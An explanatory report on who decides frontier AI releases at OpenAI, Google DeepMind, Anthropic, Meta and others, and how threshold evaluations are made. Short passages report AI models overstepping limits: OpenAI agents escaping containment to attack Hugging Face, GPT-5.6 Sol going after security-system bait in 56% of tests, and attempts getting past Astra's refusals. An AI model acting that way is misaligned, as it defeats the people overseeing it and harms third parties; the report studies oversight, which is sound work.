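A Mission Advisory Council may also have a role in safety. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (October 2026), Korbak, Wang and Balesni, safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired the week before, addressed a letter to the council, the SSC and the SAG. They wrote that all three bodies held "oversight responsibility for safety". Neither framework mentions the council, and its membership and powers are unclear.

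The table shows what each body can do about decisions on models and about changes to the frameworks.

| Body | Advise | Approve | Veto | Oversee afterwards | Be notified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAG | On thresholds, safeguards, releases and framework changes | Threat models only | No | Checks that the company follows the Preparedness Framework | Receives reports on capabilities and safeguards |
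| Chief executive or designee | Not applicable | All final decisions | Can refuse any release | Can revisit earlier decisions | Receives the SAG's recommendations |
| SSC | Can advise the full board | Not required | Can stop a release, though the framework does not provide for this | Can review decisions and demand reports | Briefings on major releases; material changes to the governance framework |
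| Full board | Not applicable | Not required | Can reverse a decision before it takes effect | Can reverse a decision or order a new course | No separate duty to inform it |
| OpenAI Ireland's board | No stated role | No stated power | No stated power | Systemic risk in the EU | Material changes to the governance framework |
| Mission Advisory Council | Unclear | No stated power | No stated power | Unclear | Unclear |

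Once OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines take effect, a head of safety could halt a model's training but would have no equivalent power to stop its release.

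## Who decides at Google DeepMind and other developers?

Google does not release a model that has reached one of its capability thresholds until someone inside the company accepts the remaining risk. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google does not say who. The rules are in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, published on 17 April 2026, the latest version listed on the laboratory's website.

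### What happens at an early warning

Google calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each one to flag models that may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google can use test scores, expert opinion or other evidence to decide whether a model has reached the alert threshold.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and analyse the risk, with help from outside experts if needed. The company then draws up a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of safeguards, such as better monitoring or stronger protection against model theft. But if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

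There can be good reasons to reset an alarm, since one that goes off for harmless models is of little use. But the people who respond to the alarm could also reset it so that the next model doesn't set it off. An independent approver would guard against that, but Google does not specify in version 3.1 of its framework who approves a response plan.

Google is a little clearer about what happens when a model reaches the critical level. Staff estimate the residual risk and write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Google then releases the model only after "the appropriate governance function" has approved it by accepting the residual risk. In April, Google added a lower tier of thresholds for significant but not severe harm. Models at that tier need the same approval, but no safety case.

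For thresholds that concern automated AI research or misalignment, the function must also approve high-risk internal deployment. Google's examples are using a model to automate AI research or build internal security infrastructure. For biological, cyber and other misuse thresholds, Google requires approval only for external release.

Google added a glossary to version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, but the glossary does not define the governance function. A new section on governance describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", with legal, compliance and safety reviews and an escalation procedure. Employees may well know who does what, but a member of GovAI's team objected in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that outsiders cannot tell who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what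 happens when internal teams disagree.

### Decisions that may never reach the approver

The governance function has to approve a release only if the model has reached a threshold. If the assessment finds that it has not, Google treats the risk as acceptable for release and further development. Google doesn't specify who makes this finding, although the finding determines whether the framework requires any approval.

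Google's latest model report, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), concluded that AI research had not significantly accelerated end to end, although some parts of the work were becoming automated and people remained involved. A model reaches Google's lowest critical level for automated research only if AI progress has substantially accelerated from historical rates. Someone who gave more weight to the automated parts might have put Argon closer to that level. This judgment matters because a model that reaches the level needs approval, backed by a safety case, before high-risk internal use. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach to the public in a blog post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, but signing the post doesn't show that they approved the release.

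Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It reassesses a later version only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the company believes the change could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Whoever makes that judgement can keep an update from reaching the governance function.

Google may also skip the full assessment for a low-risk external release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers. The governance function must then assume that the model has reached a threshold and still find the residual risk acceptable. This exception is sensible because the governance function still has to approve the release, and the company cannot use uncertainty about whether the model has reached a threshold to justify it.

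Suppose Google had built Heron, the invented model with unfinished biological filters. If the assessors determined that Heron had reached the critical level, the public release would have to wait for the governance function's approval, though a trial with a few vetted laboratories might go ahead sooner. If they determined that Heron was just below every threshold, the framework would not require that approval, and a head of safety who disagreed would have no published route to escalate the question.

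When the function reviews a release, it may consider a marginal risk analysis based on competitors' models. Google has no equivalent of Anthropic's extra approval by the board and the LTBT, so the unnamed function can accept that analysis without further approval.

### The councils Google used to name

Google was more specific in February 2025. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), it said that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve the response plan, and gave three examples:

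- the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council
- the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council
- the Google Trust & Compliance Council

The AGI Safety Council was also to periodically review how the company carried out the framework. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

Even this wording left Google a lot of freedom. It introduced the councils with "such as" and joined them with "and/or", so approval from just one of them, or from some other body, could have been enough. It had no rule for disagreements between councils.

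Google removed the names seven months later, in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025). It also began to use the phrase "appropriate governance function", and dropped both the sentence about approving response plans and a statement that a plan might put deployment or further development on hold until adequate safeguards were available. Google still makes external release conditional on approval, but it no longer mentions pausing development as a possible response.

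In November 2025, after the change, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, still listed the councils from version 2.0 in the Google entry of its comparison *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

The councils may still do the same work. On an undated page, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the company describes two of them:

- Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice-president for responsibility, co-chair the Responsibility and Safety Council. It evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles, and advises research and product teams.
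- Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council. It works with the other council on extreme risks from powerful future systems.

The three leaders are therefore senior insiders with other duties. Google does not appear to publish the councils' full membership, their voting rules or whom they report to. The description of the Responsibility and Safety Council mostly covers advice, whereas version 2.0 allowed the council to approve response plans. Two of the councils sit inside Google DeepMind. The third, the Trust & Compliance Council, appears from its name to belong to the parent company, which might give it more authority in a dispute, but Google has not said so.

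### Who approves a Google release?

The best public account of who decides at Google DeepMind is Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, which describes a Launch Review forum there that "approves model releases". Google separately reviews the many applications it builds on its models, so a model and a product that uses it may need approval from different people.

The Launch Review forum is probably the "appropriate governance function" for public releases, and the councils probably advise it or handle the harder cases. But Google did not mention the forum in version 3.1, published two months after the progress report. It has not identified the forum's members or chair, or said whether one member can block a release. It is also unclear whether the forum reviews internal deployment, which is not a launch in the usual sense.

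In the progress report, Google also describes the AGI Futures Council, whose members come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. The council is the most senior of these bodies, but it is only advisory, and its recommendations cover the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. Directors who sit on it may learn a lot about safety priorities without having a say in whether a particular model is released.

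Google has a body that approves releases, but its published rules leave unclear who makes the final decision. They provide no tie-break for a split forum and no appeal for a council that objects. They also do not specify whether the chief executive of Google DeepMind or of Google may reverse a refusal. The company has the same freedom when it changes the framework, because the "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review new versions but Google does not promise to get approval from any of them.

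There are reasons to leave out the bodies' names: large companies reorganise often, and different risks may call for different reviewers. Google could keep that flexibility by publishing a list of the bodies and their powers and updating it when they change.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2*, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model a risk level based on the risk it would pose without safeguards. That level determines which measures the model needs. The relevant research or product teams, joined by a wider group of reviewers if needed, then review an assessment of the risk that remains with those measures in place.

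Meta describes the final step in two ways. In one passage, the Chief AI Officer "or" the director may approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. In another, deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. Under the first rule, either of them can approve a release over the other's objection. Under the second, the Chief AI Officer can refuse a release that the director supports. Under both, the director cannot stop a release that the Chief AI Officer, who also supervises the director, wants.

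Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in February 2025. At Microsoft, the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision based on a written recommendation. Amazon's evaluation team reports a crossed threshold to the senior vice-president in charge of the model's developers, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards and makes a "go/no-go" decision. Amazon's framework does not specify whether every leader must agree.

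xAI, the developer of Grok, is the least specific of the four. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the company promises to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable, and describes the final decision as an overall judgement based on all the evidence. It assigns "risk owners" to reduce particular risks and watch for incidents, but does not appear to give them, or any named executive, the decision on release.

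The table gives the position under each framework, with the date of the text.

| Developer | Decision-maker | Advisory body | Board's role | Can anyone block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (April 2026) | Chief AI Officer; one passage also lets the Director of Alignment and Risk approve | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | Oversees product and regulatory compliance | The Chief AI Officer, unless the director's approval is enough |
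| Microsoft (February 2025) | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | No named council; staff submit a recommendation | General oversight | The executive officers or their delegates, by refusing approval |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Senior leadership | No named council; the evaluation team reports its results | No role apparent | Senior leadership as a group; the power of each member is unclear |
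| xAI (June 2026) | No post apparent | None apparent | No role apparent | Unclear, though the company must find the risks acceptable |

### Named executives and unnamed councils

Google has become less specific about who decides, while Meta has become more specific. Google named its councils in February 2025 and removed the names that September. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* referred to "senior decision-makers" in a centralised review. Version 2 assigned the decision to particular posts, and Meta called it more rigorous when announcing the change in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

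When a company names the post that approves releases, a director or regulator knows whom to question after a bad release, and the person who approved it can't easily blame a committee. But a single executive may be overconfident or under commercial pressure, and nobody can outvote them. A council can bring in more expertise and make it harder for one person to push a release through, if its members can insist on an answer to their objections. Outsiders don't know the members or voting rules of Google's forum, so they can't tell whether it works this way or usually follows its most senior member.

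None of these five companies has published a rule that lets a separate safety officer stop a release the main decision-maker wants. Meta's director has the most clearly defined safety role, but works under the main decision-maker. Amazon involves its security chief and lawyers, who might be able to stop a release in practice, but its framework gives neither a veto of their own.

In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticised the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI for sometimes lacking "clear decision authority". Among the developers compared here, the criticism fits Google and xAI best. Meta could fix most of its problem by changing one "or" to "and" in its framework. That change would also give its director the power to block a release.

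## Can anyone overrule the chief executive?

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release that the chief executive wants. OpenAI confirmed this existing power in agreements with two states in October 2025, but the Preparedness Framework does not mention it. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer can refuse to approve a release, but the directors normally hear of a decision only afterward.

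### What OpenAI's framework guarantees

Under the Preparedness Framework alone, the chief executive's decision is final unless the board reverses it. In a 2025 paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins and colleagues examined how far the framework binds the company. They sorted its provisions by whether each one demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action, and compared its coverage with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of dangers from AI.

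An analysis of OpenAI's safety framework found that it calls for evaluating only a small minority of the catalogued risks, encourages the company to deploy models with a medium capability for severe harm, and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones.

The finding about the chief executive is more serious than the one about coverage, because the same person also decides whether a dangerous model's safeguards are adequate. The finding about coverage is less troubling because OpenAI limits this framework to the most severe harms and handles others elsewhere. The paper's title is slightly too strong, since the board can step in. How effective this check is depends on whether directors can use their power against a chief executive who resists.

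### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors have removed a chief executive once. On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors removed Sam Altman from that post and from the board, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Shareholders could not outvote them because the nonprofit controlled the business.

The directors gave staff and investors very little explanation for removing Altman. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to him and any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the removal, signed it too. Altman had his job back within five days, and three of the four directors left the board.

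People still disagree about whether OpenAI's board fired Altman over safety. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a man suing the company alleges that it did. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a loss of trust, not concern about product safety. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion. The two explanations are partly compatible, because directors cannot oversee safety well if they cannot trust the information they get about it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

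The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last, because the staff could leave and take most of the company's value with them. Delaying a model is a much smaller step, since it does not require a new chief executive and few employees would resign over a six-week delay. The events of 2023 are therefore weak evidence about whether a board could hold back a release.

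OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework a month later. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the framework put the board at the top of the hierarchy for decisions about models.

There is now some evidence that directors use the smaller power, which is to delay a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair. Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. In the 2025 interview that Fortune published, he had declined to say whether the committee had ever held up a release.

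The testimony is a partial answer to Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. But the public does not know why the committee asked for the delays or whether Altman opposed them. If he agreed to them, the delays don't show that the committee can overrule him.

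### The conditions from Delaware and California

Altman's removal and return also set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, it agreed to form a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by the nonprofit.

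According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the SSC can require safeguards or halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". In the invented Heron case, the chief executive avoided the need for biological filters by determining that the model was below the threshold. A committee with this power could require the filters anyway, without having to show that the model was above the threshold.

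The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the same power and adds several protections:

- A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The SSC's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the information its directors get.
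- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- OpenAI must notify California before it materially changes the SSC's authority.

Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone. However, OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions count as "relating to safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell how much the approval right covers.

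### When the reviewers object

Suppose the safety reviewers want Heron to wait six weeks for its filters, and the chief executive wants to release it now. The table shows who could stop the release.

| Person or body | Can they stop it? | Must someone tell them first? | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | No | Yes, through reports on capabilities and safeguards | The chief executive can decide without them |
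| OpenAI: SSC | Yes | Yes for a major release, but not necessarily that the SAG objected | Unclear |
| OpenAI: nonprofit's board | Yes, by reversing the decision | No specific duty | The release goes ahead |
| Attorneys general | Only by persuading a court | No | The release goes ahead |
| Anthropic: RSO | Yes, if both approvers must agree | Yes | The release waits |
| Anthropic: board and Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Yes, if the case relies heavily on a marginal risk analysis; otherwise only through their general powers | Only if they must approve | The release waits if they must approve, and otherwise goes ahead |

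The SSC's power is uncertain because California's memorandum describes it in two ways. If the committee has a right of approval, Heron cannot go out until the members consent, but if it can only halt a release, Heron goes out unless they act. The California Attorney General describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice", but that practice is not public. In testimony, Kolter mentioned a "final review" of models, which suggests that the committee at least examines them before release. OpenAI said in 2024 that the SSC and the full board had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model, but did not say whether the release had needed their consent.

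The members would also have to learn of the dispute in time. They are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had any dedicated staff. Employees could help a little by alerting a director, since OpenAI lets them request a summary of the SAG's recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information.

If the SSC did not act, the nonprofit's board could reverse the decision or replace the company's directors. But according to Not For Private Gain, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board in September 2026, so most of them would be judging a company they helped to run. Within a year of the restructuring, the nonprofit must have a second director who serves only on its board, under the states' conditions. Paul Christiano, who joined the SSC that September, would meet this requirement if he sits only on the nonprofit's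 board.

At Anthropic, the RSO would be the chief executive's first obstacle. The personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that Anthropic has always been able to revise its policy, but doing so would not be quick, because the RSO must join in proposing a change and the board must approve it. Replacing the RSO might be quicker, if the chief executive has the power to do so.

The chief executive could also release Heron without the RSO's approval. That would break the policy, and staff could report it. Anthropic promises to notify the board promptly of a breach once it has confirmed the report and found a material safety risk, but by then the public would probably have the model. The directors could order its withdrawal or dismiss the chief executive, and if they refused, the LTBT could replace a majority of them, but none of these steps would be fast.

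If the RSO instead agreed with the chief executive, the specialists who objected could not block the release. When a decision is based on a Risk Report, Anthropic promises that the board and the LTBT will receive the specialists' criticism in writing. It makes no such promise for releases between Risk Reports, and OpenAI does not promise its directors written criticism in either case.

### What directors owe the public

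Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's public purpose. This protects directors who delay a profitable model for safety, but it gives similar freedom to directors who approve its release. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, which excludes people whom the model might harm.

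OpenAI's company directors have a stricter duty. On safety and security, they may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. A director therefore cannot defend an early release by saying that a delay would lose revenue, but could still argue that people need the model's benefits now. The duty is written for directors, but Altman makes release decisions as chief executive.

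Delaware's attorney general, who is outside OpenAI, can speak for the public in court. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), but it works within the company's own structure.

### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53 lets companies choose who decides on safety, so a company can comply while leaving the final decision to its chief executive. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must describe how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how their governance practices ensure staff follow the framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks,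 and both laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

A chief executive who ignores the published framework can expose the company to penalties, so it matters which document counts as that framework. For SB 53, the California law, OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework. Not For Private Gain calls this a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, partly because it does not make the SAG responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether its safeguards suffice. Overruling the SAG might therefore not break any rule that California can enforce under SB 53. Companies also contest alleged breaches, as OpenAI did over a model release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

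The EU's code of practice comes closer to requiring a separation of roles. Developers that sign it must assign responsibility for overseeing large-scale risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that the company's processes are adequate. They must also give whoever holds these responsibilities enough staff, money and information. A company could still meet these requirements without giving its overseers a veto. The AI Act itself goes further and lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the European market.

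Courts can also overrule a chief executive, though usually late. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its models' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, and names both the company and its nonprofit as defendants. The attacking agents came from OpenAI's research environment, so halting a release would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee also has authority over development, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the models.

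### Should one person decide?

The need for speed is a good reason to let one person stop a release, but a much weaker reason to let one person approve it. If Heron were already public and turned out to be helping someone build a weapon, the company would need somebody who could withdraw it within the hour, without waiting for a committee to meet. Most releases, however, can wait a few days for a second signature. A deadline for the reviewers' answer would prevent the "filibuster" that OpenAI's rules guard against, and a company could give an urgently needed defensive tool to a small group of users first.

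A single decider is also easier to hold responsible after a bad release, because committee members can blame one another. But overseers can hold that person responsible only if they know who decided and can impose consequences. When OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, it wrote "we believe" and did not name the person who decided. The events of 2023 also showed how hard it can be to dismiss a popular chief executive. Two named approvers, as at Anthropic, would keep responsibility nearly as clear.

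The chief executive also knows more than a safety reviewer does about the company's wider situation, including competitors' plans and the consequences of a delay. Some of this matters for safety, as in Anthropic's argument about the danger of pausing alone. But it also includes the commercial pressures that OpenAI's company directors must ignore when they consider safety. A chief executive depends largely on specialists' reports for information about the model itself. Directors depend on the company for information too, and GovAI notes that even Anthropic's Risk Reports rely largely on self-reporting. This dependence is a reason to give overseers their own staff and direct access to the evidence.

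Requiring a second approver also has a drawback. A safety officer who expects blame for accidents but not for delays may refuse too often, which hurts people who would have benefited from the model. An appeal to a board committee with a deadline of a few days would limit that harm. The chief executive could still get a release approved over the safety officer's objection, but would have to persuade committee members who had already read it.

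## How is a threshold or safeguard decision reached and recorded?

A committee hearing an appeal over a release would work from a written case. By then, evaluators would have reduced weeks of testing to some results and a conclusion, and the committee would have little time to recover anything the evaluators had left out. A good decision therefore depends on how staff get from evidence to a conclusion and on what they write down.

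### From tests to a written case

Evaluators usually start with quick automated tests and move on to slower, more realistic ones when the quick tests can no longer rule out danger. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes both kinds of test for biological weapons. On one multiple-choice virology test, human experts scored 22.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. Weaker models also beat the experts, so Anthropic uses the test only to follow the trend. Longer tasks require a model to plan how to acquire a pathogen, including the laboratory work. On one of these, Opus 4.6 scored 0.912, above Anthropic's warning level of 0.8.

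Two further steps involve people. In expert red-teaming, specialists spend days trying to get dangerous help from the model. An uplift trial compares the scores of people who have the model with the scores of people who don't, and the ratio is the uplift.

Staff then weigh the results, which may conflict, and write the case that goes to the people with authority over the decision.

### Why companies act on "cannot be ruled out"

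A company can conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or find that the company cannot tell. When the company cannot tell, it often applies the safeguards anyway as a precaution.

The reason is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose the filters for Heron, the invented model, would cost its developer $5 million in delays and wrongly refused questions. Suppose releasing Heron without them would cause $1 billion in expected harm if it had crossed the biological threshold. If the filters work, they are worth their cost whenever the chance that Heron has crossed the threshold is above $5 million ÷ $1 billion, or 0.5%. Few evaluation teams could show that the chance was lower than that.

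Precaution also saves time, because a developer can add protections now and keep testing instead of delaying the model's release until a slow trial shows whether it needs them. But once the protections are in place, the company has less reason to find out.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. It put Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections meant to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and keep most attackers from stealing the model. Sonnet 4 stayed at the baseline, ASL-2.

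The uplift trial helps explain the difference. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Anthropic, the internet group scored 25%, people with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%. The uplift was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4, against a threshold of 2.8.

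Opus 4 was therefore below the threshold, but the margin of error on its score included the threshold. The threshold uplift of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 2.8 × 25% = 70%, and Anthropic gave the Opus 4 score as 63% plus or minus 13 points, a range of 50% to 76%. The range for Sonnet 4 was 31% to 53%, well below the threshold.

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the models over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, though it made critical errors that would stop many attackers. In the uplift trial, every participant who used Opus 4 made at least one critical mistake.

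Anthropic wrote in the models' system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a release, that it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for ASL-3 for Opus 4. It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold. Under the RSP in force at the time, the decision belonged to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the RSO, Jared Kaplan. Anthropic added classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, vetting for users exempt from the classifiers, rewards for outsiders who found ways past them, and tighter security.

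Anthropic first applied ASL-3 as a precaution and has since required it for any model of similar or greater ability. It did not repeat the uplift trial or the Deloitte red-teaming for Opus 4.6, and the February 2026 report gives the Opus 4 results instead. Repeating the trial would not have changed which safeguards applied, but without it nobody can say how much more help the newer model gives, which matters if ASL-3 is no longer enough.

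A company can also be wrong about its safeguards. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a personal blog post on ai.rud.is. A gap that long must have begun before the February report, in which Anthropic rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons "very low but not negligible".

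### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, which was then its threshold for automated AI research. Its automated tests were mostly no longer useful for this. Anthropic reported that the model was at or near the maximum score on most tasks in one internal set. On a second set the model scored 0.613, and Anthropic would have treated a score below 0.6 as ruling out that level of ability. The model did worse on hard software problems, solving about 21 of 45. Anthropic estimated, with low confidence, that the overall pace of progress had been steady for a year.

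Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. Staff said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked the organisational knowledge to set priorities.

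They also estimated how much more productive the model made them. The estimated gains ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, so the typical respondent felt twice as productive. The mean was 152%, according to the system card quoted by lifearchitect (2026) in *The Memo*. The pace of AI progress did not necessarily double, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still wait just as long for computing power.

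Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold, even though it scored above the level set for ruling that threshold out. As with Opus 4, the chief executive and the RSO were responsible for the decision, and the company recorded it in the system card and then in the Risk Report. The finding is odd given that in 2025 Anthropic took precautions with Opus 4, which had scored below its biological threshold.

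In practice, Anthropic did some of what the RSP would have required if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, without declaring that it had. The model already had ASL-3 protections, and Anthropic chose to publish a Sabotage Risk Report, which argues that the model is unlikely to undermine the company's work in dangerous ways. The RSP required a case of this kind for models that had crossed the threshold.

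In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic could release the model under ASL-3 but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down. He objected to going ahead based on a staff survey, but added that every other developer's system was worse.

### METR's criticisms of the survey

METR (2026), the risk assessor, reviewed the February report's section on automated research and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But it found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating an important field of research.

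Most of the detailed criticism in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concerns the survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. If all 16 respondents had put it at 45%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold.

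The wording may also have led staff to give lower answers. Anthropic told them that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the threshold had been reached, and the key question appeared under a label about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR, which had run randomised trials on the subject, doubted in any case that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work.

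Five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five but did not follow up in the same way with people whose answers implied low risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It warned that an employee may find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than in a survey.

METR considered the phrase "none of the participants" inaccurate because one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. The other fifteen participants had put the chance below 50%. When METR wrote the version of its review that raised no objection to how Anthropic presented the evidence, it assumed the company would correct the phrase.

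Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was far from fully automating research. METR also objected that AI could speed up progress dramatically while people still chose the direction, for example if models wrote all the code and ran and analysed all the experiments. The threshold in the RSP that Anthropic adopted that month covered dramatic acceleration as well as full automation, but the survey addressed only full automation. For dramatic acceleration, Anthropic had the estimate of steady progress, in which it had low confidence.

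Anthropic had explained the follow-ups in the system card before METR's review. It wrote that the five had been thinking of "an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and that it expected such assessments to become much more ambiguous. It told METR that the person who gave no direct answer "was clearly answering something different". Both explanations may be true, but neither addresses METR's main objection, which was to the choice of answers. Anthropic does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply.

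### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI described the threshold as "crossed".

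A model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target given only a broad goal.

Immediately after the precautionary finding, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, isolated its test environments, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It took these steps more than three weeks before it was sure they were necessary.

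On 1 September OpenAI published more of the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws in its training data, so staff built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

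This is much more direct evidence than Anthropic had in either of its cases, because Astra carried out an actual attack and OpenAI didn't have to rely on a proxy for one. OpenAI still had to use some judgement, since the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and it described results on a browser and an operating system. But it would be hard to argue that Astra was safely below the threshold.

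The evidence on safeguards was weaker. In tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. About one attempt in twelve got past Astra's own refusals, and OpenAI relied on classifiers and monitoring to catch those. OpenAI gave no figure for how well all the layers worked together. It was also still running a new round of attacks on the safeguards when it said it believed they sufficiently minimised the risk.

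Staff also tested whether the model would break the rules on its own initiative, by giving it extremely hard or impossible tasks and leaving security systems nearby as bait. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging about Astra's behaviour, but it does not show how Astra would respond to a skilled person trying to misuse it.

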